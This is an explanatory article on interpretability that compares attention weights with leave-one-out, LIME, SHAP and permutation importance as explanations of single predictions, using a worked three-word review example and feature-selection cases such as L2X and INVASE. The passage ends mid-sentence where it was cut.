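# Attention Weights as Explanations of Single Predictions, Compared with SHAP and LIME

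## What attention weights are and why people read them as explanations

Attention is a component of many neural networks, including most large language models. It combines information from different parts of an input by taking a weighted average, whose weights are called attention weights. They are non-negative and add up to 1, and the network computes new ones for every input. Each weight corresponds to an identifiable part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image. Researchers and developers therefore often display the weights as a heatmap, with heavily weighted parts in a strong colour, and present it as the reason for the network's output. Whether this is justified has been disputed since 2019.

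A sample is one input for which a model makes a prediction, such as a film review or a patient's medical record. A feature is one part of a sample, such as a word in the review or a diagnosis in the record. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and these usually serve as the features. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and transforms these vectors in a series of stages called layers. The vector at a given position partway through the layers is called a hidden state. It describes only one token at first but may later contain information from other positions, so the hidden state at the word "hollow" may also reflect other words in the review.

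### How a network computes the weights

The most common form of attention today comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, a network that relies on attention to move information between positions. At each position, the network multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The network matches queries with keys, and the value vector holds the content that a position can pass on.

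To update position *i*, the network takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position *j*, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The network then divides each dot product by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores push the next step into a region where the training signal almost vanishes, so they added the division. Their keys had 64 entries, which meant dividing by 8.

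The next step is the softmax function. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and divides each result by their total, which makes them add up to 1. These are the attention weights. Finally the network multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

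Here α_ij is the weight that position *j* receives when the network updates position *i*, and o_i is the result. Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. The queries and keys alone determine the weights, and therefore which positions the network takes information from. The effect of that information depends on the value vectors and on everything the network computes afterwards.

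Each such computation, with its own three matrices, is called a head. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer and stacked six layers in its encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence, so the encoder had 48 heads. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each head produces 20 × 20 = 400 weights, for a total of 19,200. Anyone who wants to show a single heatmap has to pick one head or average over several, and the formula doesn't specify which to choose.

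Attention predates the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added it to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Earlier recurrent translation networks encoded the whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector, and their quality dropped sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the hidden states of all source words, and their network computed a separate weighted average of them for each word of the translation. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

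Their model computed the matching scores with a small feedforward network, vᵀtanh(W₁h + W₂Q), instead of the transformer's dot product. Here h is the hidden state of a source word, Q is the query, and v, W₁ and W₂ are learned. This is called additive attention, after the sum inside the brackets. The softmax and the weighted sum are the same as before, with the hidden states serving as the value vectors. Jain and Wallace (2019) tried both forms in *Attention is not Explanation* and found the results generally comparable, so the argument about explanation depends little on which form a model uses.

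### A review of three words

In this example, a very small model with one layer and one head scores film reviews. A positive output means a favourable review, and a negative output means an unfavourable one. In the review "slick but hollow", the three tokens have unnormalised weights of 1, 6 and 3 after the exponential step of the softmax. These add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. For simplicity, each value vector is a single number, here called the content score, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism.

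| Token | Unnormalised weight | Attention weight | Content score | Weight × content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slick | 1 | 0.1 | +4 | +0.4 |
| but | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| hollow | 3 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |

The output is 0.4 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.2, which indicates a slightly negative review. A heatmap of the attention weights would show "but" in the strongest colour, with twice the weight of "hollow" and six times that of "slick", even though "but" contributes zero to the sum. A reader could easily find a reason for the high weight, since "but" often marks the point where a review turns. However, the heatmap shows only the third column of the table, and the output also depends on the fourth.

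### Why researchers took the weights for reasons

Several properties of attention weights lead people to read them as explanations. The weights are part of the computation that produces the output, whereas many other explanations come from a separate procedure. They require no extra computation, because the network has to calculate them anyway. They add up to 1, so they look like shares of a total. They also change with each input. A linear regression applies the same coefficients to every sample, but an attention model may give the word "but" a weight of 0.6 in one review and 0.05 in the next, so the weights look like an explanation of the individual prediction. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) add that the weights link the input to the rest of the network and that training adjusts them to suit the task.

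The name probably also encouraged people to read the weights as explanations. "Attention" suggests a person concentrating on something, usually for a reason. The early papers relied on this comparison, although a softmax over dot products is very different from human concentration.

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the first attention model and, with it, the first attention heatmaps. They printed four translations as grids, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other and the attention weight as the brightness of each cell. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal because the two languages largely share their word order. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the word order reverses and the bright cells ran in the opposite direction. They took the grids to show which source positions counted as more important for each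 translated word. Translation is a favourable case for this reading because a bilingual reader can check the grid against their own knowledge of which English and French words correspond.

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied attention to image captioning in *Show, Attend and Tell*. Their network represented a picture as a 14 × 14 grid of locations and computed 196 weights, one per location, for each word of the caption. They enlarged these weights to the size of the picture and smoothed them, which gave each word a heatmap with a bright patch over part of the image. They wrote that this adds "an extra layer of interpretability", and they used it to investigate mistakes, such as a caption that put a clock in a woman's hand. Their technical description was more careful. For the version of the model that averages over locations, they describe the weight as the relative importance to give to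 a location "in blending" the vectors together, which is exactly what the formula computes. A location's importance in the blend is different from its importance for the output, but the heatmaps made it easy to mistake the first for the second.

Doctors may need to justify a decision about one patient, and even an accurate model is of limited use if it cannot help them do so. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built an attention model to predict heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures in 18 months of a patient's visits. It distinguished patients who later developed heart failure from controls about as well as an ordinary recurrent network did. Both had an AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.79 for logistic regression. The model assigns an attention weight to each visit. It also computes a second set of coefficients for the contents of each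 visit, but these can range from −1 to 1, so they are not attention weights in the sense used here.

RETAIN has a reputation as an early case of attention used as explanation, and Jain and Wallace list it among the works that make such claims. What Choi and colleagues actually displayed was something else. The weight on a visit, they wrote, tells us which visit is influential "but not why". To find the contribution of a single medical code they used this formula:

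$$\omega(y, x_{j,k}) = \alpha_j\, W\left(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k}$$

The visit's attention weight α_j is only the first factor. The others are the learned vector for code *k*, its adjustment by the second set of coefficients β_j (⊙ means multiplication entry by entry), the output matrix W, and the input value x, which is 1 when the code is present. RETAIN's plots correspond to the last column of the film review table, so the contributions can be negative. When the researchers added two heart medications to one patient's record, the medications made negative contributions and the predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap of them could not have shown these contributions. The formula is limited because it holds α and β fixed, although changing the record would also change them in the running model.

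The most quoted statement of the general view comes from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), who wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace later quoted this as a summary of what the field commonly believed, but left out the condition that followed, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs". Li and colleagues gave machine translation and summarization as examples of such tasks. A sentiment model returns one score for a whole review, so the score doesn't align with any particular word. The original claim therefore doesn't cover a review such as "Slick but hollow", or most of the classification tasks to which people later applied it. Vaswani and colleagues were also cautious, and mentioned only "as side benefit" that attention within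 a sequence could make models more interpretable.

Jain and Wallace stated the belief behind the heatmaps, which had been mostly implicit, that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the model's outputs. As far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated it. Their first example is a negative film review in which a heatmap highlights the word "waste", and they concede that it is tempting to hold that word responsible for the negative prediction. One of the two had presented attention as a source of interpretability in earlier work. Their negative findings started the dispute of 2019. Looking back on the dispute in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) calls the reading of weights as "importance" abstract and ill-defined, and points out that an attention module's input is not necessarily the model's input. In a network with many layers, most attention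 weights apply to hidden states rather than words.

### What kind of explanation is at issue

A local explanation, also called a per-sample explanation, accounts for the prediction on one input, such as "The word 'hollow' lowered the score of this review." A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, such as "This model relies heavily on adjectives." A feature's global importance is its importance to the model over an entire dataset. According to Bibal and colleagues, people use attention mainly for local explanation. Some researchers also use it globally, by studying what a given head does across many sentences, and have found heads that connect verbs with their direct objects. Such a finding can be sound without explaining why one review received a score of −0.2.

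LIME and SHAP, two widely used ways of scoring the features behind a single prediction, are post-hoc methods, which means they work on a finished model from outside its normal computation. Attention weights come from inside the model, so some researchers have called attention models "inherently interpretable" and expected them to give more trustworthy explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that such models should pass the same tests as post-hoc methods. The film review shows why these tests are needed, because the model did use the weight of 0.6, but only to multiply a zero.

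The same paper distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, a distinction on which most of the later debate depends. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Either can occur without the other. For instance, a second network trained on explanations written by humans may learn to produce fluent justifications for the first network's predictions that may not describe what the first network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none, because it can lead the judge to trust the model more than is justified.

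Human approval of an explanation therefore doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct predictions, but the highlights would not reflect how the model works. Much of the early evidence for attention has the same weakness because it concerns plausibility. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments agreed well with intuition, and Xu and colleagues reported that theirs corresponded very strongly with it.

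Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so no such explanation can be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also point out that every heatmap, including one of attention weights, relies on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently. A word like "but" may well matter because of how it changes the effect of the words around it, which a single number per word can't show.

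In these terms, the question is whether the attention weight on a feature measures that feature's part in a single prediction. This question is local because it concerns one prediction. It is also about features, so a weight on a hidden state answers it only if that hidden state can stand for the token below it. Finally, it is a question of faithfulness, which a convincing picture cannot establish. The answer would be an attribution score, a number that expresses one feature's part in one prediction. For "slick but hollow", where the model's output is −0.2, the question is whether the weight of 0.6 on "but" is that word's attribution score.

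## What permutation importance, LIME and SHAP measure

Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP all treat a model as a black box. They change the input, run the model again and compare the results in the same way whether or not the model contains attention. This makes them a useful comparison for the attention weight of 0.6 on "but". Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on a feature, whereas LIME and SHAP score how much each feature of one input contributes to one output.

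### Permutation importance

Suppose a hospital has a table with one row per patient, columns for age, blood pressure and so on, and a record of who later developed heart failure. To find the permutation importance of age for a trained model, an analyst measures the model's average error on this table, then shuffles the age column and leaves the other columns and the outcomes unchanged. The column still contains the same ages, but most patients now have someone else's, so the ages no longer carry information about the patients. The analyst measures the error again, and the increase is the permutation importance of age.

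Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define this for any model *f*. Let Y be the outcome, X₁ the feature under study, X₂ all the other features and L the loss, which is a measure of error. If *a* and *b* are two samples drawn independently, then

$$e_{\text{orig}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\{f,(Y, X_1, X_2)\}, \qquad e_{\text{switch}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\{f,(Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\}$$

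and the importance of X₁ is either the ratio e_switch / e_orig or the difference between the two. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles when the feature is scrambled, and a ratio of 1 means that nothing changes. A ratio below 1 is possible if, for example, the model treats a feature as a sign of high risk when it actually goes with low risk. Breiman's original version of 2001 used a single random shuffle. Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of one patient's feature with another patient's record, which removes the luck of the shuffle.

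Permutation importance describes one trained model. Some analysts instead train a second model without the feature and compare the two models' errors, but as Fisher and colleagues point out, this doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature. The second model may have learned to recover the missing information from other features.

Correlated columns cause a different problem. If a table contains both age and year of birth, shuffling age can produce a patient who is 30 years old and born in 1940. A model that uses both columns may make large errors on such patients, even though age adds almost no information beyond year of birth. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that this rise in error need not shrink as the two columns become nearly identical.

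Permutation importance is global because it averages over a dataset, not because it shuffles values. Fisher and colleagues used their measure to study COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, through a class of substitute models that reproduce its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain any particular defendant's score. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* also describes a local variant, which holds one sample fixed and redraws one of its features.

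Permutation importance does not score the words in "slick but hollow", because it shuffles columns of data, and word positions in reviews do not form meaningful columns. The third word is "hollow" in one review and "the" in another. An analyst could create a column for whether each review contains "hollow" and shuffle that, but the result would measure the word's importance across all the reviews, not in this one.

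### Leave-one-out

The simplest local method removes one feature from one input and records the change in the output:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

Applying it to the small film review model requires deciding what happens to the attention weights when a word is removed. Here the word's unnormalised weight is removed too, and the softmax divides the remaining weights by their new total. Without "but", for instance, the remaining weights of 1 and 3 become 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5. An empty text has no weights to normalise, so its output has to be chosen, and here it is 0.

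| Words kept | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 (chosen) |
| slick | 1 | 4 |
| but | 1 | 0 |
| hollow | 1 | −2 |
| slick, but | 1/7, 6/7 | 0.571 |
| but, hollow | 6/9, 3/9 | −0.667 |
| slick, hollow | 1/4, 3/4 | −0.5 |
| slick, but, hollow | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | −0.2 |

The leave-one-out effects follow from the last four rows. They are +0.467 for "slick", +0.3 for "but" and −0.771 for "hollow".

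The word "but" has a content score of 0, yet removing it lowers the output from −0.2 to −0.5 because the attention weights must add up to 1. When "but" is present, it has a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the other two words, whose weighted average score is negative. When it is removed, their weights add up to 1 and their negative score counts in full. Including "but" therefore moves the output closer to 0, whether the rest of the review is positive or negative.

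Leave-one-out measures each word's effect only in the otherwise complete review, which can be misleading when words duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", and either word is enough to make the prediction negative, removing one of them changes very little and both receive scores near zero. The effects also need not add up to the model's output. In this example they sum to about −0.005, while the output is −0.2.

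### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model is usually linear, so it gives each feature one coefficient, and these coefficients are the explanation. Copies that resemble the original input count for more in the fit. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

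$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here *z* is an altered copy and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros that records which features the copy keeps. The kernel π turns the distance D between the copy and the original into a weight, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complicated explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the explanation to a fixed number of words, because a reader can't make sense of hundreds of coefficients.

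*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes the standard version for text. LIME randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, then which ones. It replaces every occurrence of those words with a placeholder for an unknown word and runs the model on the resulting copy. The distance between the copy and the original is the cosine distance, which is 1 − √(k/d) for a copy that keeps *k* of *d* distinct words. For a review with three distinct words, the distance is 0.18 when one is removed and 0.42 when two are. Once it has enough copies, LIME fits the linear model by ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients.

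"Slick but hollow" has only eight versions, so no sampling is needed. If all eight count equally and there is no penalty, each word's coefficient is the average output of the four versions that contain the word minus the average of the four that don't. For "slick" this is 0.968 − (−0.667) = +1.635. The coefficients for "but" and "hollow" are −0.449 and −1.985, and the constant term is 0.55. For the complete review, the linear model gives 0.55 + 1.635 − 0.449 − 1.985, or about −0.249, while the real output is −0.2. LIME's linear model is an approximation that may be inexact even for the input it is meant to explain.

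### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a prediction, the features are the players and the output is the winnings. One adds the features one at a time, in some order, and notes how much the output changes when each arrives. The change depends on which features are already present, so one repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. With *v(S)* for the output when only the features in the set *S* are present, the Shapley value of feature *i* among *d* features is

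$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Three words can arrive in six orders. A given word comes first in two of them, last in two, and directly after each of the other words in one.

| Word | Added first (1/3) | Added second (1/6 for each case) | Added last (1/3) | Shapley value |
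|---|---|---|---|---|
| slick | +4 | +0.571 after "but", +1.5 after "hollow" | +0.467 | +1.834 |
| but | 0 | −3.429 after "slick", +1.333 after "hollow" | +0.3 | −0.249 |
| hollow | −2 | −4.5 after "slick", −0.667 after "but" | −0.771 | −1.785 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.2, which is the model's output minus its output of 0 for the empty text. Shapley values always add up to this difference, which is the main reason people describe them as dividing up a prediction. The column for words added last contains the leave-one-out effects, so leave-one-out is one part of the Shapley calculation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out the same relationship in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* for methods that cover up patches of an image.

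The row for "but" has effects in both directions, each moving the output towards zero. After "slick", "but" lowers the output from 4 to 0.571, and after "hollow" it raises the output from −2 to −0.667. The average is negative only because the drop after "slick" is larger than the rise after "hollow".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which applies Shapley values to machine learning models. They consider explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, as LIME does. They require that the scores and a baseline sum to the model's output (local accuracy), that an absent feature score zero (missingness), and that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present (consistency). They show that, for a given definition of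 an absent feature, only Shapley values satisfy all three properties.

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. Lundberg and Lee therefore devised KernelSHAP, which gets the same values from LIME's kind of regression. It uses no complexity penalty, and it replaces the kernel with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

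where M is the number of features and |z′| is the number that a version keeps. LIME's weights decline as words disappear. KernelSHAP's are symmetric, so a version with one word counts as much as a version with one word missing. For 20 words, each of these gets a weight of 0.05, while a version with half the words gets about one millionth. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the complete text, which means that the linear model has to match those two exactly. In practice KernelSHAP draws a sample of versions instead of using them all, so its results are estimates.

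In the film review, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the six versions between the empty text and the complete review. KernelSHAP therefore differs from the equally weighted LIME fit only in that it must match the model's output exactly for those two texts. This requirement changes LIME's scores into the Shapley values.

### Why LIME and SHAP are local

LIME and SHAP are both local methods, although people often describe SHAP or both as global. The L in LIME stands for "local", and Lundberg and Lee write that they focus on methods that explain a prediction "based on a single input x". Each run produces scores for only one input.

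The confusion about SHAP probably comes from its use of data. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) correctly lists SHAP among the local explanations, but contrasts it with LIME by saying that it computes Shapley values "using the entire dataset". SHAP does usually need other samples, because it has to replace absent features with something. If a patient's age is absent, it may run the model with the ages of other patients and average the outputs. The scores still describe the prediction for the one patient, with the other patients used for comparison.

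A linear model shows the difference. Suppose it multiplies each feature x_i by a fixed coefficient w_i. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of a feature is w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), where E[x_i] is the feature's average in the data. The coefficient of age is the same for every patient, but if it is positive, the SHAP value of age is positive for patients older than average, negative for younger ones and zero for a patient of average age.

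SHAP values become global when someone combines them over many samples. The usual way is to take the average absolute value over *n* samples:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|\phi_i\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\right|$$

Without the absolute values, a feature that scores +2 in half the samples and −2 in the other half would average zero and look irrelevant. Suppose the film review model also scores "slick but funny", and "funny" has the same unnormalised weight as "hollow" but a content score of +2. The Shapley values are +1.623 for "slick", −1.294 for "but" and +0.671 for "funny". Over the two reviews, the average absolute value is 1.729 for "slick" and 0.771 for "but". For "hollow", it is 0.892 if the review without the word counts as zero, and 1.785, higher than "slick", if that review is left out. The ranking therefore depends on how reviews without the word are counted. It also doesn't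 show that "but" matters about five times as much in "slick but funny" as in the other review, although its attention weight is 0.6 in both.

A ranking of features by SHAP values measures how far each feature moves the model's output, while permutation importance measures how much each feature helps the model predict correctly. If a model relies heavily on a useless feature, that feature will have large SHAP values, but shuffling it may not increase the error at all. Sarpong and Commey describe a method called SAGE that combines the two ideas by dividing the model's accuracy over a dataset, rather than one output, into Shapley values.

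LIME can also contribute to a global view of a model. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users a small set of explained predictions, chosen to represent the model. One of their examples is a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of a single post picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. They then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation of one post gave them reason to suspect a problem, and the count over the dataset established that it was general. They also warn that a feature can be important globally and unimportant for a particular input, or the reverse.

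### The scores side by side

| Word | Attention weight | Leave-one-out | LIME, equal weights | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slick | 0.1 | +0.467 | +1.635 | +1.834 |
| but | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.449 | −0.249 |
| hollow | 0.3 | −0.771 | −1.985 | −1.785 |

Ranked by absolute value, "but" comes first under attention and last under leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values. If any of these three methods measures even roughly how much a word contributes to a prediction, then the attention weight of 0.6 is not the attribution score of "but".

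The other methods also rank the words differently. Shapley values put "slick" first, while LIME and leave-one-out put "hollow" first. Shapley values and LIME differ because they weight the contexts to which a word can be added differently. The equally weighted LIME fit gives each context a weight of 1/4, whereas the Shapley value gives 1/3 each to adding the word first and adding it last, and 1/6 to each context in between. "Slick" has its largest effect, +4, when it is added first. "Hollow" has its largest, −4.5, when it is added second, after "slick", a context that gets only 1/6 in the Shapley value. The methods also differ on whether "but" makes the review more positive or more negative, because it raises the output of the complete review but lowers the output on average over the possible contexts.

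Something similar happens in larger models. Lopardo and colleagues applied several methods to one prediction of a sentiment model they had trained. All of the methods gave "questionable" a high score, and LIME marked it as negative. Attention weights can't be negative, and the largest one was on "popular", which none of the other methods ranked first.

### What the user has to choose

Before LIME or SHAP can give a score, the user has to make several choices, the most important being what "removing" a word means. In the film review, the removed word was deleted completely. If LIME replaces the word with a placeholder instead, the result depends on the placeholder's own weight and content. If the placeholder had the same unnormalised weight (6) and content (0) as "but", replacing "but" would change nothing, and leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values would all give "but" a score of exactly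 0. Lopardo and colleagues similarly derive, for the one-layer attention model they analysed, that LIME's score for a word is close to zero when the word's attention weight times its value vector is about the same as the placeholder's.

In a table of patients, the user has to choose background data to fill the gaps. By default, KernelSHAP draws the missing values independently of the remaining values, which can create the same impossible patients as shuffling does. Another option is to draw only values that fit the rest of the record, so a patient born in 1940 always gets a suitable age. The two options give the same answer only if the features are independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, some researchers recommend independent draws in almost all cases because they show what the model itself does with a feature, while others reject them for risk management because the model was not trained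 on the unrealistic inputs they can create.

The ranking of words also depends on the baseline, the score used when no words are present. The example used the empty text's score of 0, but a user could reasonably choose the average score of all reviews instead. If that average were 0.3, every Shapley value would fall by 0.1, and "hollow", at −1.885, would overtake "slick", at +1.734, in absolute size.

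LIME also needs a kernel to weight the versions of the review. If the kernel is so narrow that only the complete review and the three versions with one missing word get any weight, the linear model can match all four outputs exactly, and its coefficients become the leave-one-out effects. The score of "but" then changes from −0.449 to +0.3. The meaning of LIME and SHAP scores therefore depends on these choices, however much or little they damage reliability in practice.

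### What each method costs

Attention weights are available after one run of the model, but the other methods need more runs. The table gives the number of runs for a review of 20 different words or, for permutation importance, for 1,000 patients with 20 features each.

| Method | Number of model runs | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | one per word, plus 1 | 21 |
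| LIME | one per altered copy | 5,000 with 5,000 copies |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | 1,048,576 |
| KernelSHAP | versions × background samples | 200,000 with 2,000 versions and 100 samples |
| Permutation importance, one shuffle | patients × (features + 1) | 21,000 |

The user chooses how many copies, versions and background samples to use, and using fewer makes the estimates less stable. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features. Models made of decision trees are an exception because TreeSHAP can compute their exact values quickly.

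The time this takes depends on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes. Zhao and colleagues consider SHAP less practical for language models with billions of parameters, where every run takes a lot of computation and a prompt may contain thousands of tokens.

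## Attention as feature selection for each input

Attention weights take little compute to obtain and are specific to each input, so they can be read as a list of the features that mattered for it. This reading assumes that the weights depend on the input, select features, and explain the output. Only the first is true by construction. The weights can vary between inputs without selecting any features, and even when they do select features, they may not explain the output.

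To select some features, a network has to give the others a weight of exactly zero. Softmax can't do this, because its results are always positive. Treating small weights as zero isn't safe either. In "slick but hollow", "slick" had a weight of only 0.1 but still offset two thirds of what "hollow" took away. Designers who want real selection often replace softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is the number that makes the remaining weights add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax uses a threshold of 1.25 and gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

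Instance-wise feature selection chooses a separate subset of features for each input, while global feature selection keeps the same features for every input. An instance-wise method might use blood pressure and age for one patient and a single laboratory value for another.

### The switch example

Even perfect selection can fail to explain an output. Suppose a model has three independent features: a switch that is 0 or 1, and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each +1 or −1. Each feature takes its two values equally often. The output is x₁ if the switch is 1 and x₂ if it is 0. A perfect selector puts a weight of 1 on x₁ when the switch is 1 and on x₂ when it is 0, and a weight of 0 on the other two features. The weighted sum then equals the correct output for every sample, but the switch always gets a weight of 0 even though it determines which input is used.

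Permutation importance gives the three features equal scores. Shuffling the switch changes its value in half of the samples. In half of those, x₁ and x₂ differ, so the output has the wrong sign and the squared error is 4. The average error therefore rises from 0 to ½ × ½ × 4 = 1. Shuffling x₁ changes its value in half of the samples, and the output depends on x₁ in half of those, so the average error again rises to 1. The same holds for x₂.

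The local comparison uses the sample in which the switch is 1, x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, and averages the output over the possible values of absent features. Adding the switch first leaves the average output at 0. Adding it after x₁ raises the average from 0.5 to 1, after x₂ from −0.5 to 0, and last from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of the switch is therefore 0.5/6 + 0.5/6 + 1/3 = 0.5. The table also includes a sample that differs only in x₂.

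| Feature | Permutation importance | Shapley value when x₂ = −1 | Shapley value when x₂ = +1 | Selector's weight in both samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

When x₂ is −1, flipping the switch would change the output from +1 to −1, yet the selector gives the switch a weight of 0. This is because the switch only determines which feature enters the weighted sum and adds nothing to the sum. When x₂ is +1, flipping the switch would not change the output, but the selector's weights are the same as before, so a heatmap of them can't distinguish a prediction that depended on the switch from one that didn't.

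The weight of 0 on x₂ is easier to defend, because changing x₂ alone does not change the output in either sample. The Shapley value of x₂ differs from 0 only because the calculation includes cases in which the value of the switch is unknown. The selector's weights therefore accurately record what entered the sum, but they do not show why x₁ was selected.

### Why trained selectors leave out the switch

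The switch problem also arises in practice. L2X, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, and INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, are two well-known methods for instance-wise selection. In both, a selector network reads all the features and outputs a mask *s*, a list of ones and zeros, and a predictor network sees only the features with a one. Training adjusts the two networks together to maximise

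$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}\bigl(y \mid m(x,s)\bigr) - \lambda R(s)\right]$$

where *m(x, s)* is the input with the unselected features hidden, *R* grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. INVASE uses the formula in this form, while L2X fixes a maximum number of features instead.

INVASE also has a third network, a baseline that takes all the features as input. The predictor learns from the true labels rather than the baseline's outputs, so *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats the predictor as the model that INVASE explains. A hospital that used INVASE to explain a model it had already trained would instead get feature selections for INVASE's predictor.

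Joint training favors a selector that leaves out the switch, a feature that determines which of several distinct groups of features produces the label. The selector can use the switch to choose the right group, then omit it. The group itself indicates which rule the predictor should apply, so including the switch would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that the best solution under such a penalty omits the switch. In their medical example, the switch is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If the level is abnormal, heart imaging helps predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could highlight the relevant image without showing the troponin value that made it relevant.

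A selector can also make the prediction itself and encode it in its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor then identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, although one pixel's value isn't enough to distinguish ten digits. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the result in the pixel's position. To confirm this, they scored the same selections with a model trained on random subsets of pixels, which had not learned the selector's encoding. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

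Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give this problem a precise definition. A selector has no label leakage if knowing which features it selected adds nothing to what their values reveal about the label:

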